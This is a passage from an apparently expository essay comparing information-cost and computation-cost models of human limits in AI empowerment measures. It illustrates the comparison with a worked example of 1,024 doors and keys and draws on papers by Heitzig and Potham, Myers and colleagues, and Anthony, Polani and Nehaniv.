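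In Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, Myers and colleagues paired their assistant with a program trained to imitate people. In a cramped kitchen, the pair averaged 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' method. This is weak evidence for modelling the person's behaviour, because the two methods also differ in how well they work in large environments. Myers and colleagues did not test their assistant with real people.

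An assistant can also use another program's predictions in place of a record of the person's behaviour. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a writing assistant that estimates how much influence a person's next words would have. It uses a language model's uncertainty about those words as an upper limit on that influence, and learns to write the predictable passages itself. Human limits affect this estimate only as far as the language model has learned them from text.

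A model of behaviour also matters for people the assistant isn't trying to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* simulates an assistant that increases one user's effective empowerment while a bystander pursues their own goals. The assistant reduced the bystander's effective empowerment in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions. Both simulated people followed fixed policies, but real bystanders might adapt. How well they adapted would depend on their limits.

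### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal g, a model of human behaviour predicts what the person would do if they wanted it. C(g) is the probability that they would then attain it, reduced for any delay. The person's power is

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers all the goals, and ζ sets how much reliability matters. Two goals that a person can always attain give 1 bit for any ζ. Four goals that they can each attain half the time also give 1 bit if ζ is 1, but 0 bits if ζ is 2.

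Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be greater than 1, because they want a choice between two certain outcomes to count for more than a choice between two coin tosses. They recommend 2 for its symmetry. Someone who can bring about any of k outcomes at will has a power of log₂ k. When ζ is 2, someone who gets each outcome with probability 1/k whatever they do has a power of −log₂ k. This symmetry is not evidence about how much people value reliability.

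The human model is an explicit input to this measure, so a designer can include either an information cost or a computation cost in it. For a perfectly rational person making a single choice, with ζ equal to 1, power is at least as large as channel capacity. Heitzig and Potham point out that this no longer holds for a person with limits.

Modelling those limits changes how a robot behaves. Suppose a person orders a robot to do A or B but gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, C is 0.89 for each goal. If it asks for one confirmation first, C rises to 0.96, but a second confirmation would lower it slightly. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot maximizing channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because that measure doesn't account for mistakes.

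People can also be wrong about what they can do. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) therefore uses two estimates of a person's success. It uses the person's own estimate to model how they act and the robot's estimate to calculate their power. If someone is confident that a broken key will work, they will try it, but their confidence doesn't increase their calculated power.

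### A thousand doors

Suppose a person stands in a hall with 1,024 locked doors and a table of 1,024 labelled keys, one for each door. They can take only one key. Their goal may be to go through a particular door or to stay in the hall. They have already attained the goal of staying, so it adds 1 to the sum. Delay doesn't matter, and ζ is 2. If they find the right key with probability p, their power is log₂(1 + 1,024p²).

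In the information-cost version, the key they take can carry at most 6 bits of information about the door they want. They always take a key, and all wrong keys are equally likely. Choosing the right key every time would take 10 bits, so p must satisfy

10 − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂ 1,023 = 6,

where H(p) is the uncertainty about whether they take the right key, and the next term is the uncertainty about which wrong key they take otherwise. The solution is p ≈ 0.69, which gives a power of about 8.9 bits. The order of the keys on the table does not appear in the equation, so sorting them changes nothing.

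In the computation-cost version, the person can check at most 16 labels, and stays in the hall if they don't find the right key. If the keys are in order, the person can always find the right one by halving the row ten times, so their power is log₂ 1,025, or 10 bits. If the keys are unsorted, the chance that the right one is among the 16 they check is 1/64, so their power is log₂(1 + 1,024/64²) = log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 bits.

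The table also shows what happens if someone adds another 1,024 doors and their keys.

| Limit | Keys | 1,024 doors, ζ = 2 | 2,048 doors, ζ = 2 | 1,024 doors, ζ = 1 | 2,048 doors, ζ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 bits | Sorted or unsorted | 8.9 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| 16 checks | Sorted | 10.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 16 checks | Unsorted | 0.32 | 0.17 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Suppose the keys are unsorted, ζ is 2, and an assistant can either sort the keys or add the new doors. An assistant that assumes a 6-bit limit will add the doors, because they raise its estimate of the person's empowerment by 0.7 bits and sorting doesn't change it. An assistant that assumes a limit of 16 checks will sort the keys, because that raises its estimate by 9.7 bits. It will also expect the new doors to do harm, since they halve the person's chance of finding any particular key.

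Whether new doors reduce empowerment depends on ζ. With k checks and N unsorted keys, each door adds (k/N)^ζ to the sum. When ζ is 2, the doors add a total of k²/N, which falls as N grows. When ζ is 1, they add k whatever N is, so new doors make no difference to a person with 16 checks. New doors reduce empowerment at any ζ above 1, but when ζ is 1.1, it falls only from 3.53 bits to 3.44. The difference between the two models on sorting depends much less on ζ. Even when ζ is 1, sorting the keys adds 5.9 bits under the limit on checks and nothing under the limit on information.

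The result for new doors also depends on whether the person has a fixed capacity for information or a fixed price for it. A Boltzmann model with β at about 7.7 also gives a success rate of 0.69 with 1,024 doors. If β stays the same when the number of doors doubles, success falls to 0.53, and power rises only to 9.1 bits. With 4,096 doors, power falls back to 9.0. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for such a person, the best number of options is about

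(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With the information cost, the best number of doors in this example is about 2,270, whether or not the keys are sorted. With the computation cost, the best number for a person with 16 checks is 16 if the keys are unsorted and 65,536 if they are sorted. Both costs can therefore imply that a person has too many options, but only the computation cost makes the best number depend on how the options are arranged.

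The other measures of empowerment give different answers in the same hall, and sorting changes neither of them. Channel capacity is 10 bits because each key opens a different door. Drawing a key at random 1,000 times, as in Du and colleagues' sampling method, would open about 640 different doors and give an estimate of 9.3 bits.

Effective empowerment does depend on whether the keys are sorted, but it can be high even when the person often makes mistakes. If the person wants each door equally often, someone with 16 checks has an effective empowerment of 10 bits with sorted keys and 0.27 bits with unsorted keys. The person with a 6-bit limit also has the full 10 bits, although they open the wrong door 31% of the time, because they use every key equally often and each key has a different effect. Someone who picks keys at random has 10 bits for the same reason. If the person with 16 checks took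 a random unchecked key whenever the search failed, their effective empowerment with unsorted keys would rise from 0.27 to 10 bits, but their goal-attainment power would rise only from 0.32 to 0.36.

### Can the information limit be refitted?

A limit of 6 bits and a limit of 16 checks describe people with different abilities, so part of the gap in the table comes from the choice of numbers. A fairer comparison fits both limits to the same person. Suppose an assistant watches a person search the unsorted keys with a limit of 16 checks. The person opens the right door one time in 64, and otherwise no door opens. The assistant learns all 10 bits about which door the person wanted when they succeed and nothing when they fail, so the mutual information between the door they want and the door that opens, if any, is 10/64, or about 0.16 bits.

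With a capacity of 0.16 bits, the information-cost model fits this behaviour exactly and also gives a power of 0.32 bits. But once someone sorts the keys, it still predicts success one time in 64, although the person now succeeds every time and has a power of 10 bits. Even if the person always took a key, as in the earlier calculation, 0.16 bits would allow a success rate of only about 4%.

If the assistant fitted the capacity to sorted keys, it would make the opposite error. Because the person always succeeds, it would infer a capacity of at least 10 bits and expect them to find every key on an unsorted table too. In both cases, it would see no benefit in sorting the keys.

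A defender of the information-cost model can reply that capacity depends on the environment, so the assistant should estimate it again after the keys are sorted. Heitzig and Potham's example of a human model, which combines habits with Boltzmann choices, allows β to vary from one state to another. This gives a robot a reason to lead people to states where they choose better. Matching the person's success rate with the keys would require a β of about 2.8 before sorting, and about 11.5 afterward if the success rate is then 99%.

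With enough data, the model can fit both environments if it uses a separate capacity for each. But the assistant needs to know the capacity for sorted keys before it decides whether to sort them, and it can't learn that from the person's behaviour with unsorted keys. A model that needs a new capacity for every environment can't predict the effects of changes the assistant hasn't made yet.

The assistant could estimate the new value from other people who have used sorted keys, or it could sort the keys and see what happens. Myers and colleagues' assistant learns the second way, by trial and error. Trial and error may be good enough when a change takes little effort and is easy to undo, such as rearranging a menu on a screen. It is much less suitable for rebuilding a kitchen or replacing the software that an office depends on.

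The computation-cost model can predict the benefit in advance, but only if it includes the right procedure. Suppose the person doesn't notice that the keys are in order and keeps checking them at random. Sixteen checks then find the right key one time in 64, as before, and the person has 0.32 bits of power instead of the predicted 10. An assistant that infers a computation budget from past behaviour, as Jacob and colleagues do, could learn from searches of unsorted keys that the person makes 16 checks, but not whether they would search sorted keys by halving. The assistant might have to sort the keys and also tell the person that they are sorted.

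### Remembering only some of the options

A person may also be limited by how many options they can remember. In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv study an artificial agent with this kind of limit that moves north, south, east or west on a grid with walls. In one example, the 64 possible sequences of three moves lead to only 16 different places. With a limit of 4 bits, the agent keeps 16 sequences, one for each place, and loses no empowerment. With a limit of 3.58 bits, it keeps 12 and gives up the four places that the most sequences lead to.

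This is called bandwidth-limited empowerment. *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, a later paper by the same researchers, presents it as a form of bounded rationality that uses only information theory. The limit is measured in bits, but it restricts the number of sequences in memory, so it is a computation cost in the sense used here.

The difference matters in the hall of doors. Suppose one person has memorized which keys open 16 of the doors, and another checks 16 unsorted keys each time. If they want each door equally often, both succeed one time in 64. But the first person can open 16 doors reliably, which gives them a power of log₂ 17, or 4.1 bits, compared with 0.32 bits for the second. Adding 1,024 new doors reduces the power of the second person but not the first. An assistant therefore has to know which computation is limited, as well as how much of it the person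 can do.

Anthony and colleagues limit what the agent remembers but not its search; it examines every short sequence before deciding which ones to keep. A person in the same position would have to try all 1,024 keys before choosing 16 to memorize.

The method does reduce the search when sequences are long. To plan 15 moves, the agent examines all sequences of five, keeps 16, extends each by another five moves, and repeats. It examines 33,792 sequences in total instead of about a billion. Salge and colleagues report that one motive for this approach was to make empowerment more cognitively plausible.

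With small amounts of noise, the agent tends to keep sequences of actions that end far apart, because an accidental step is then less likely to turn one outcome into another. This resembles a sensible preference for clearly different options. But Anthony and colleagues did not compare the agent's choices with human memory, and they stopped using the measure to decide how desirable a state is and used it to pick out useful sequences instead. The later paper leaves open how to choose the limit.

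No published study appears to have estimated the same people's empowerment with both the information-cost and computation-cost models and compared the estimates with what those people could achieve. Du and colleagues tested their assistant with people but did not model how those people made decisions. Heitzig and Potham's paper is theoretical, and they leave the empirical tests to a companion paper.
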